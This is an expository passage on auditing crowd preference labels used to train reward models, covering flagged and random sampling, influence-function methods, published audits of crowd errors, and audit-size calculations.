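A developer can list suspect labels with little effort by training a reward model on the labels and finding the comparisons where it scores the rejected response higher. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model trained partly on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs. They also had GPT-4 Turbo assess the responses. Its preference matched the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the label both before and after training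 on the dataset, but on only 34% of those where it had disagreed both times. These two percentages must exclude the pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo had no preference, which made up 73% of the dataset.

No expert relabelled the flagged pairs, so the 26% are candidates for review, not an error rate. Two models may also be wrong in the same way about what is helpful. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model trained on all the human labels disagreed with 25% of them in the Anthropic dataset and 20% in a set of summaries. *RLTHF* notes that wrong labels and hard comparisons are mixed together in a reward model's scores, so a developer can't tell from a flag whether the label is wrong or the comparison is hard.

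This method also misses some of the errors that most need a spot-audit. If a reward model has learned the crowd's preference for long, reassuring answers, its scores will match the wrong ibuprofen labels, and the method may flag the one rater who chose the short answer.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, got around this by judging the labels against a small set of trusted comparisons. They trained a reward model on 15,000 labels from the "helpful" part of Anthropic's dataset, then estimated how each label affected the model's performance on the trusted set. The influence of a label $d_i$ is

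$$I(d_i) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d_i)$$

where $\ell(d_i)$ is the loss on that label, $L_{\text{val}}$ the loss on the trusted set, $\nabla$ the direction in the model's parameters that increases a loss fastest, and $H$ a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the label more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted comparisons. The researchers used an approximation, because the exact calculation is impractical for a large model.

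To look for a bias towards length, they used trusted comparisons in which the better response was also concise. To look for sycophancy, or favouring responses that flatter or agree with the user, they used trusted comparisons in which the better response did neither. Each experiment used the 100 labels with the most harmful influence and 100 random ones. Four annotators then judged the pairs again in shuffled order, without seeing the original labels, and could call a tie.

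| Experiment | Sample | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Length | 100 flagged | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Sycophancy | 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |
| Sycophancy | 100 flagged | 55 | 36 | 9 |

Flagging raised the yield of wrong labels from 13 to 47 in the length experiment and from 33 to 55 in the sycophancy experiment. If the annotators had been forced to choose, about nine of the 18 ties in the first row would probably have gone against the crowd, raising the number of apparent errors from 13 to 22.

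The figures are less reliable as error rates. Two of the four annotators had co-written the paper, and none was a domain expert, so they could easily have missed a mistake that only a pharmacist would catch. The two random samples also came from separate training sets built from the same dataset, yet 13% of the labels were wrong in one and 33% in the other, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance. The training sets may have differed in quality, or the annotators may have judged more strictly in one experiment.

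Flagging also missed most of the errors. If 13% of the 15,000 labels in the length experiment were wrong, the flagged sample contained only 47 of about 1,950 wrong labels. The method's accuracy also depends heavily on the trusted set. In a test with deliberately reversed labels, it scored 0.80 with concise trusted answers, where 0.5 is guessing. With long trusted answers it scored 0.20, which means it tended to flag correct labels instead of the reversed ones. A developer therefore has to suspect a bias before building a trusted set that can expose it.

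### Combining flagged and random samples

A developer can have both the high yield of flagging and an honest error rate by sampling the flagged and unflagged labels separately. Suppose that a reward model flags 1,000 of the 10,000 health labels. The pharmacist checks 100 flagged labels and finds 40 wrong, then checks 100 of the others and finds 10 wrong. Each rate has to count in proportion to the size of its group:

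$$\frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000}\times 40\% \;+\; \frac{9{,}000}{10{,}000}\times 10\% \;=\; 4\% + 9\% \;=\; 13\%$$

Pooling the samples gives 50 errors in 200 labels, or 25%, which is nearly twice the right figure because flagged labels make up half of the audit but only a tenth of the dataset. Each flagged label that the pharmacist checked represents 10 labels in the dataset, while each unflagged label checked represents 90.

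By the same numbers, there are 400 wrong labels in the flagged group and 900 outside it, so a developer who corrected only the flagged group would leave more than two-thirds of the errors in place. Splitting the pharmacist's time evenly between the two groups gives the overall estimate a margin of error of about 5.4 points, compared with 4.7 for a simple random sample of 200, but it gives the developer about 40 flagged errors to study instead of about eight.

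Reviewing only flagged labels can badly understate the error rate. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used software to flag about 11% of the 50,000 labelled photographs in ImageNet, a widely used test set. Crowd workers confirmed enough of the flags to put the error rate for the whole set at 6%. Experts then reviewed samples from both groups and found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Because the unflagged group was much larger, the estimate for the whole set rose to nearly 20%. More than half of the errors in the unflagged sample were images that fitted two labels equally well, so the share of plainly wrong labels was lower.

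### Correcting a total

Sometimes a developer wants to know something other than the error rate, such as how often the longer response is really the better one. The crowd's answer is available for every comparison but may be biased. The expert's answer is more trustworthy but covers only a sample. The difference correction combines them:

$$\text{estimate} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S} (e_j - c_j)$$

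Here $c_i$ is 1 if the crowd chose the longer response in comparison $i$ and 0 if it chose the shorter. The expert's choice in comparison $j$ is $e_j$, scored the same way, though a tie can count as one half. $N$ is the number of comparisons, and $S$ is a random sample of $n$ of them that the expert has judged.

Suppose the crowd chose the longer response in 64% of the 10,000 comparisons. In a random sample of 200, the crowd chose it 130 times and the pharmacist 106 times. The average gap is (106 − 130)/200, or −12 percentage points, so the corrected figure is 64% − 12% = 52%. In the pharmacist's judgment, quality did not justify most of the crowd's apparent preference for long answers.

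The pharmacist's sample alone would have given 53%. The correction improves on this slightly because the sample happened to include too many comparisons where the crowd preferred the longer response (65%, compared with 64% overall). The correction can also reduce the margin of error, from about 6.9 points to 5.6 if the pharmacist and the crowd differed on 36 of the 200 comparisons.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) developed this kind of correction for cheap answers from a machine-learning model, but crowd labels can be used instead. The estimate stays unbiased even if the cheap answers are badly biased, because the same bias appears in both parts of the formula and cancels out. But when the crowd's labels predict the expert's poorly, the correction can add more noise than it removes. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies the cheap answers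 by an adjustable weight. At a weight of zero, the estimate uses only the expert's sample.

The cancellation requires a sample that is random, or one drawn with known probabilities and weighted correctly. It also assumes the expert's answers are correct; a later section covers expert errors. The main limitation is that the method corrects a total, not the individual labels. The developer now knows that the crowd chose the longer response too often, but not which of the 9,800 unreviewed labels are wrong. Reversing 12% of them at random would make many correct labels wrong.

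### Making shared errors visible

If the overall error rate is 13%, the errors might be spread evenly across topics. Or, if drug interactions make up a tenth of the set, the crowd might get half of those comparisons wrong and only 9% of the rest. Sampling by topic shows the difference and lets the developer send each topic to the right specialist.

A few prolific raters can dominate a simple random sample, so it is better to take a few labels from each of many raters. This helps to separate individual mistakes from shared ones. If two raters produced most of the labels that the pharmacist overruled, the problem lies with those two, but if the overruled labels come from 20 raters and nearly all reward a confident tone, the habit is shared.

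In the sample of 200, the pharmacist preferred the shorter response 94 times and the longer one 106 times. Suppose that the crowd got 30 of the first group wrong and six of the second. It would then have missed 32% of the better short answers but only 6% of the better long ones. Independent mistakes would be very unlikely to produce this difference, but it doesn't prove that length itself misled the raters, since longer answers may also be friendlier. The pharmacist's written reasons could help to settle that.

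Sessions matter when choosing labels because the same rater may judge differently after hours of work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesised that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels.

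If the effect exists, it could be hard to see in an overall figure. In one illustration, strain affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. The overall figure moves by only three points, which is less than the margin of error of a random sample of 200. Adding raters wouldn't cancel the shift, and if they share working conditions, they would also add less information than the same number of independent raters. For raters in groups of $n$ whose judgments have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by $1+(n-1)\rho$. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is an assumption, because nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

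An auditor can use ordinary records to check whether strain leads raters to favour comforting responses. Timestamps show how long a rater had been working, and the prompts show how much distressing material they had recently read. The developer can draw labels from early and late in the same raters' sessions, and from before and after runs of distressing prompts, then have experts judge them blind. If raters favour comforting responses more often than the experts do in the late labels but not in the early ones, strain becomes a more plausible explanation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would count the absence of such a drift against their hypothesis.

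Late prompts may be harder, and a new model or a change in the guidelines can alter labels at the same time. Comparing similar topics within a period when the model and guidelines stayed the same rules out some of these explanations. A stronger test would give raters the same comparisons, randomly choosing who sees each one early in a session and who sees it late. Usually only the developer or its labelling contractor can run this test, because public datasets often lack reliable rater identities and almost never record what each rater had read before.

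## What audits have found about crowd error

Developers rarely publish audits of their own labels. Most of the evidence comes from academic work, along with an early OpenAI paper with an unusually frank account of its raters and a review by a company that sells expert labels. Overall error rates vary widely. Min and colleagues alone found 13% in one random sample and 33% in another. The published work is more useful for identifying the mistakes crowds tend to share than for estimating an overall error rate.

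### Shortcuts that are quick to check

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes one of OpenAI's first attempts to train a language model on human choices. The researchers wanted a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters from Scale AI picked the best of four summaries of a text, and made about 60,000 such choices for each kind of text.

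Raters strongly preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones, although the model had learned to copy rather than to write better than people. In a test on 1,024 Reddit posts, with three raters voting on each, the majority preferred the model's summary 96% of the time. For news articles the figure was 84%. The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Simply using the first three sentences of a Reddit post, which requires no model, worked slightly better. Raters preferred those sentences to the human summary 97% of the time and to the model's summary 55% of the time.

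The raters' preference for copied text was partly sensible, because the guidelines told them to mark down inaccurate summaries and didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries themselves, they found 26 accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the model before training. But they pointed out that accuracy doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. They suspected that raters were taking a shortcut, since a rater can see in seconds whether a sentence appears in the post but has to read the post and think about it to check a paraphrase.

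Raters may have had good reason for some of these choices. The researchers cut long posts to 500 tokens, or very roughly 400 words, and under the guidelines raters had to penalise information that didn't appear in the text. A human summary of the full post could mention something from the missing part, and a rater would then be right to reject it. But this would have to happen very often to produce a figure of 96%.

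The researchers also ran what amounts to a small spot-audit. Two of them judged each of 100 comparisons that five raters had already labelled, for the Reddit summaries and for a second task in which raters picked the happiest of four continuations of a story. With four options, two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

| Judges compared | Reddit summaries | Happy story continuations |
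|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 46% ± 2 | 38% ± 2 |
| A rater and a researcher | 38% ± 5 | 44% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 61% ± 5 | 62% ± 5 |
| A rater and a researcher, if all errors were random (calculated) | 52% | 47% |

On both tasks the researchers were much more consistent than the raters. If the raters' mistakes were random, a rater should agree more often with a consistent researcher than with another error-prone rater. This happened with the stories. With the summaries, raters agreed with each other more than with the researchers, so something other than the researchers' standard was leading the raters to the same answers.

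The last row of the table puts a number on this. Suppose that everyone is aiming for the same best answer, and that mistakes fall evenly on the other three options. The agreement between a rater and a researcher, beyond the 25% expected by chance, is then the geometric mean of the agreement within each group. For the summaries, this gives

$$25\% + \sqrt{(46\%-25\%)(61\%-25\%)} \approx 52\%$$

The actual figure was 38%, 14 points lower. For the stories, the same calculation gives 47%, close to the 44% the researchers found.

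The difference between 46% and 38% has an error margin of about 5.4 points, so it could be chance if the published margins are single standard errors. The 14-point shortfall is harder to dismiss, although its calculation assumes that both groups find the same comparisons difficult. The figures here come from the paper's appendix table. The main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, but that number seems to come from the wrong row of the table.

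Even if the audit is accurate, it doesn't show what the shared habit is. The 100 comparisons used summaries the model wrote before it had learned to copy, so they are weak evidence about copying. The 96% result is better evidence, and the two findings together make a fairly strong case.

The quality control may have made the problem worse. Scale taught the task to a few trusted raters, collected comparisons on which several of them agreed, and used these as gold questions for everyone else, removing freelancers who did badly. If the trusted raters were already checking for copied text, this procedure would have selected for people who did the same. Scale only sometimes checked quality against the researchers' own answers. Ziegler and colleagues admitted they had not detected the problem while the labels were coming in, and OpenAI changed its process in 2020.

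### Confidence and polish over accuracy

A rater who can't check a claim may go by how sure it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this on now-obsolete models such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. They asked one group of crowd raters to mark responses for ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and refusal to answer. A separate group gave the same responses an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it by much less.

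In their second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions that made the models sound either authoritative or unsure. Since the tone could change how many errors a response really contained, they marked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their marks with the crowd's.

The crowd found too few factual errors overall, and missed more of them when the response was assertive. According to the researchers, cautious responses contained fewer factual errors than responses in the normal tone, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd thought they contained more. A habit of judging truth by tone can explain that reversal, while a general tendency to overlook errors can't.

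These raters were paying attention. Hosking and colleagues had mixed in responses to a different prompt as a check, and in their first experiment raters scored these lower than the genuine ones more than 97% of the time. Raters also agreed reasonably well on factual errors, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A developer who relied on gold questions and agreement rates would have had no reason to worry about these labels.

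In the attention check, raters also marked the misplaced responses as less factual, although the guidelines told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspected that raters form a quick impression of a response and let it affect all their other judgments. If so, asking raters about accuracy separately would only partly solve the problem, because their answers would still depend on that impression.

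Across all the responses, the crowd's scores for quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. Different people gave the two scores, so the correlation doesn't come from one rater repeating the same verdict. It also doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high scores for quality, since a model that answers correctly may also sound more confident.

The comparison with experts is limited because the "experts" were the researchers, who had proposed the hypothesis and written the hidden instructions. They could probably recognise the authoritative responses, and they might have looked harder for mistakes in them. They acknowledged that their marks were not strictly unbiased. They weren't specialists in the subjects of the responses, which ranged from news to how-to guides, so they may have missed errors too.

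### Two audits of leaderboard votes

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, collects preference labels from anyone who visits and uses them to rank models. The visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). By early 2025 the site had collected more than three million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Two groups have rechecked samples of these votes and reached very different conclusions.

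*Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports an audit by the researchers who ran the site. They drew 160 votes at random from contests between GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, and two weaker models. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the answers blind, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The students agreed with the visitors 73% to 83% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that the votes were of decent quality. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement between students to prompts with no correct answer, and most of the additional disagreement between students and visitors to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

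The choice of contests inflates these agreement rates. GPT-4 Turbo won most of the time whoever was judging, so two people could agree often without noticing the same things. The last column below shows how often they would agree if each chose GPT-4 Turbo at their actual rate but independently of the other.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges compared | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
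| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and first expert | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and second expert | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and first expert | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and second expert | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

In the contests with Llama 2, the visitors agreed with the first expert no more often than chance would predict, while the two experts agreed with each other much more often, which suggests a good deal of crowd error. In the contests with GPT-3.5, the second expert agreed more with the visitors than with the other expert, so there is little sign of crowd error. The calculation is rough because it treats every verdict as a win for one side, and a rate near 75% from 160 comparisons has a margin of error of about seven points. Even so, the two sets of contests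 gave quite different results, which the overall range of "72% to 83% agreement" does not show.

The labelling company Surge AI later reviewed 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example it gave, the visitor preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. In the other, the visitor preferred an answer that claimed a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so the vote is wrong if accuracy matters.

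Surge's heading called the votes "52% wrong", but two examples can't show that the other disagreements were equally clear. Surge also doesn't say how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them, whether the judges could see the original votes, or how it counted ties.

How ties are counted could alone explain much of the gap between the audits. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an earlier paper from the same project as the Berkeley audit, notes that researchers can compute agreement with or without ties. Suppose the visitor and the auditor both pick a winner in 300 of 500 comparisons, and pick different ones in 75 of those. In the other 200, at least one of them chooses "tie" or "both bad", and their labels match in only 40. They disagree 25% of the time if we count only the comparisons in which both picked a winner, and 47% of the time (235 of 500) if we count them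 all.

If Surge did leave out ties, its 52% disagreement rate would be very strange. An auditor choosing at random between two answers would disagree with half of the votes, so 52% would mean that the votes had almost nothing to do with quality. Yet visitors in the Berkeley sample preferred GPT-4 Turbo to its weaker rivals in roughly four out of five contests, much as the experts did.

How the votes were selected probably also mattered. The Berkeley researchers used lopsided contests. If Surge's sample included more contests between similar models, its auditors would have seen more pairs with no clear winner and disagreed with visitors more often, even if every visitor had been perfectly attentive. Surge might also have picked votes that looked doubtful, in which case the 52% would be the error rate for a targeted sample.

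Both sides have a commercial interest. Surge works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025), and stands to gain if developers lose faith in volunteer votes. Chen said in that interview that optimising for the leaderboard is "basically optimizing for clickbait". Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, a business that had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena was still an academic project when the Berkeley researchers did their audit, but they were checking the quality of their own data. Their audit still deserves more weight than Surge's because they published their procedure and results in enough detail for others to find fault with them.

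Arena doesn't appear to have published a reply to Surge. Its response to *The Leaderboard Illusion* dealt with other matters, such as how developers test unreleased models on the site and how Arena retires old ones. Arena had already partly conceded the charge that visitors reward length and formatting when it reported in August 2024 that its ranking changed after it controlled for answer length and formatting such as headings and lists. Such a correction can make the ranking fairer, but it can't identify the wrong votes or help when a false answer is as short and plain as the true one.

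Surge also claims, without giving measurements, that visitors skim for two seconds before voting. Carelessness would produce mostly random error, whereas a shared taste for formatting favours whichever model uses more of it. Counting disagreements can't distinguish the two. Filtering out raters who often disagree with others may not help either, because those raters aren't necessarily careless. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that even carefully recruited annotators often disagree on subjective prompts.

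### Missed context

Some responses look fine until one reads the conversation before them. Replies to a person in distress are a good test because they can sound kind and still dismiss the person.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) reports on 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and the other offered support. Three experts and a crowd rated the replies on 21 questions, such as how much the supporter validated the other person's feelings. The crowd's average rating was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions.

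These were ratings of single conversations, not preference labels. If the crowd is equally generous to every reply, its generosity cancels out in a comparison. Generosity causes wrong preference labels only if the crowd is more generous to bad replies than to good ones.

One set of conversations suggests this can happen. In 48% of the cases where experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowd rater had described it as validating or understanding. No two experts split this way. One supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", and the experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One of four crowd raters agreed, while the others thought the reply validated the person's feelings, showed understanding, or encouraged them to say more.

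The 48% overstates how often the crowd as a whole was wrong, because one rater's error is enough to count toward it. But even the crowd's average agreed less with the experts than the experts did with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median agreement between experts was 0.58. The detailed results give 0.33 for agreement between the crowd and experts, although the paper's discussion gives 0.20. In the one set where crowd raters received an hour of training, they still didn't reach the experts' level.

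Kumar and colleagues thought that the raters may have paid too little attention to the conversation, or may have given supporters credit for meaning well, but their study can't separate these explanations. For nine of the questions, the people who had asked for support had also rated the replies they received. On six of these, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were, which should make a developer cautious about siding with the experts.

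The researchers suggested that both groups were just being polite, which would make them look similar even if neither judged empathy well. That may be right, but the people who received the replies are surely the best authority on whether they felt understood. An expert's judgment is more reliable when the guidelines cover whether a reply follows good counselling practice or is likely to help later.

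Machine translation offers an older comparison, with many more judgments. For years, organisers of the field's annual contest had used crowd raters to score some of the entries. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warned that raters who see isolated sentences can't detect errors that appear only across sentences, and suggested that expert translators would make finer distinctions. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, then had professional translators review ten sets of translations from the 2020 contest in each of two language pairs, without telling them which sets were by people and which were by machines.

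In the contest, crowd raters scored a human translation from Chinese into English lowest of nine entries. This may be partly because they compared each entry with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original, and a good translation can differ from the reference. Freitag and colleagues therefore also collected new scores from a crowd and from professionals, showing both groups the original text and using the same scale of 0 to 6. Four of the ten Chinese-to-English results show how the crowd's scores differed from the professionals'.

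| Translation | Professionals' score (rank) | Crowd's score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Human A | 4.34 (1) | 5.09 (2) |
| Human B | 4.29 (2) | 5.03 (7) |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 4.03 (3) | 5.04 (5) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 3.98 (7) | 5.11 (1) |

The crowd's scores are so close together that its ranking means little and doesn't show that the crowd preferred machines. The crowd mostly failed to see a difference that the professionals saw clearly. Each average covers 2,000 segments of text, enough for individual errors to largely cancel out, yet the professionals' gap of 0.36 between Human A and THUNLP disappeared in the crowd's scores. Nearly all of the crowd's members must therefore have missed what the professionals saw.

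The crowd did better on English-to-German translation, where it ranked two of the three human translations first and second and the other fifth. The professionals put all three at the top. A separate group of professionals, who marked every error instead of giving a score, also put all the human translations at the top in both language pairs. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, though each group had only six members.

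Missing context is at most part of the explanation, because both groups could scroll through the rest of the document, even if the crowd didn't do so. Lack of skill is just as plausible, since a fluent sentence with a subtle mistranslation will satisfy a reader who doesn't compare it closely with the original. Today's translation systems presumably make fewer mistakes than those of 2020, but this would make the crowd's task harder because the remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle.

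### Raters who use AI

Some raters use a chatbot to make the judgment for them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for this. One contractor told him that people are "let go for it all the time". Two of his sources worked for Mercor, which said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

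Other contractors check for AI use. According to an internal document, AI-detection software is unreliable, so these reviewers should not rely on it and should judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of a single clue. The signs include repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and tasks finished very quickly. Reviewers must not tell suspects what gave them away, because this would make AI use easier to hide. They may not use AI themselves, even to correct their grammar.

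These methods suit written feedback much better than preference labels. A critique can show a chatbot's style, but a click looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose the response. A rater who asks a chatbot which response is better and waits a minute before clicking would leave almost no trace. Nobody has published an estimate of how many labels come from chatbots. Cox's account rests on documents and a few anonymous interviews, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is.

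Cox also spoke to a contractor for various AI companies who sometimes chose the worst response on purpose, or chose at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That's reasonable when several people label each comparison, because the others will usually outvote one saboteur.

Majority voting can't correct a chatbot's errors if every rater copies its answers. Suppose again that each rater alone is wrong 25% of the time, and that a chatbot gives everyone the same verdict and is wrong 15% of the time. Any single rater would produce better labels by copying it. With three raters per comparison, copying makes almost no difference, because the majority vote of independent raters is wrong 15.6% of the time. With nine raters, the independent majority is wrong only 4.9% of the time, while nine raters copying the chatbot are still wrong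 15% of the time, even though their agreement rate rises to 100%.

Real raters would phrase their questions differently and get somewhat varied answers, so the effect would be weaker than this, but using different chatbots might not restore much independence. Kumar and colleagues had models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic rate the same supportive replies, and the three agreed with one another about as well as the human experts did. Much of this agreement was probably on the right answer, because the Google model, which they compared with the experts, matched the experts far better than the crowd did. A crowd rater who consulted such a model about empathy might well give a better label. A developer would then have fewer wrong labels, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes would be ones that other raters also make.

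## How large and how frequent audits must be

When a developer wants to estimate an error rate, find a rare fault or notice a change, the audit's usefulness depends on the number of labels the expert reviews and hardly at all on the size of the whole set. A rule such as "review 2% of the labels" is therefore hard to justify for these purposes, although it is easy to budget for. To deter careless work, however, the developer has to review a share of all the labels, because a rater responds to the chance that someone will check a given label.

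| Aim | Reviews needed | Audit rate, 10,000 labels | Audit rate, 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate an error rate near 20% to within 5 points | 246 | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| Estimate it to within 2 points | 1,537 | 15% | 0.15% |
| Have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of labels | 299 | 3% | 0.03% |
| Detect a rise in error from 15% to 25% | 91 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| Deter rushing, in the example worked out below | One label in ten | 10% | 10% |

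Few projects do these calculations. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) observed that people who build datasets usually choose the size of a quality check ad hoc, often make it too small, and report an error rate with no margin of error.

### Estimating an error rate

For a random sample, the number of reviews $n$ that gives a margin of error $m$ with 95% confidence is roughly

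$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

where $p$ is the error rate the developer expects. With $p$ at 20% and a margin of 5 percentage points, $n$ is 246. With a margin of 2 points, it is 1,537.

The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, which matters only when the expert reviews a sizeable share of the labels and so leaves fewer unchecked. For a set of 10,000 labels, the required sample falls from 246 reviews to 240, or from 1,537 to about 1,330. For a million labels, the reduction is negligible.

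Halving an audit's margin of error takes four times as many reviews. The extra reviews are worthwhile only if a more precise estimate could change what the developer does. For example, if the developer plans to rewrite the guidelines whenever more than 10% of the labels are wrong, an estimate of 20%, give or take five points, is already precise enough to make that decision.

The 246 reviews are also enough only for the overall error rate. If they are spread evenly across ten topics, each topic gets about 25, and the margin for a single topic is about 16 points. A developer who wants to know the error rate on medical prompts to within 5 points needs about 246 medical reviews, and about 246 more to do the same for law.

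The usual margin-of-error formula works badly when errors are rare. If the expert finds two wrong labels in 200, the formula gives an error rate of 1%, plus or minus 1.4 points, so the interval includes rates below zero. Klie and colleagues recommend exact intervals, which are calculated directly from the probability of drawing each possible number of errors. Here the exact interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

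### Finding a rare fault

Suppose that in 1% of the labels, raters preferred a response that gave ten times the proper dose of a drug. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen labels include none of these is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at 299 labels. If the fault were in one label per thousand, it would take 2,995 labels to get below 5%.

If an audit of 299 labels finds no cases of a particular fault, that fault probably affects less than 1% of the set. A set of a million labels could still contain thousands of cases.

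One case doesn't show a pattern. With one case in 299, the exact 95% interval for the fault's frequency runs from about 0.01% to 1.9%, or from 1 to about 185 labels in a set of 10,000. The case may also be one rater's slip. If 15% of the labels are wrong, the pharmacist will overrule about 45 of the 299, and a few of those will look odd to anyone who reads them all.

The expert has to review 628 random labels to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases of a fault that affects 1% of labels. It usually costs less to follow up the first case. If that case involves a dose, for example, the developer can search for other prompts about doses and have a pharmacist judge a new random sample of them. The new count should exclude the original case, because including it would make the fault look more common than it is.

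A clean result from a targeted sample gives no assurance about the rest of the data. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies searches in which a filter selects items for review and may miss relevant ones, as in legal discovery. It proves that no amount of checking among the selected items can put a useful limit on what the filter missed. To rule out $m$ missed items among $N_0$ unselected ones, an auditor has to check on the order of $N_0/m$ unselected items.

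The same reasoning applies when a reward model flags 1,000 of 10,000 labels as suspicious. To be 95% sure that fewer than 90 dosing errors remain among the 9,000 unflagged labels, the pharmacist must review about 290 of them and find none. To be equally sure that fewer than nine remain, the pharmacist must review about 2,550, again finding none. Random audits soon become impractical for serious but very rare faults, and the developer must instead search for specific dangers that someone has thought of.

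### Noticing a change

An error rate can be accurate in March and wrong by April. To detect a rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the number of reviews is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. To detect a rise in the error rate from 15% to 25%, the audit needs 91 labels. The developer would raise an alarm if the expert found 20 or more errors among them, compared with the about 14 expected at the 15% rate.

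This assumes that the developer knows the old rate exactly. If the 15% is an estimate from an audit of the same size, each audit needs about 197 reviews. Detecting a smaller rise, from 15% to 17%, takes about 2,040 reviews even when the old rate is certain.

At 20 reviews a day, the expert finishes the 91st review on the fifth day. If the raters produce 2,000 labels a day and the developer trains on them as they arrive, 10,000 labels will have entered training by then. About 2,500 of them will be wrong, instead of the usual 1,500. The audit also has a one-in-five chance of missing the rise in errors, in which case the bad labels keep coming. At this pace, a two-point rise would take more than three months to detect.

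The delay matters because a developer can't easily undo the effect of bad labels on a trained model. Deleting the labels doesn't change a reward model already trained on them or a language model trained with that reward model. OpenAI noticed the copying problem in its 2019 summaries only after collecting the labels.

### Auditing each batch before use

The developer can avoid that exposure with no extra reviews by holding back each week's 10,000 labels until the expert has judged 91 drawn at random from the whole batch. This delays the labels by up to a week, and the developer has to repair any batch that fails.

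Smaller batches shorten the delay but require more reviews, because the expert must review 91 labels from each batch. With daily batches of 2,000, the expert would review 455 labels a week, and the audit rate would rise from 0.9% to 4.6%. The extra reviews are easier to justify for a developer who retrains every night than for one who retrains once a month and gains little from daily batches.

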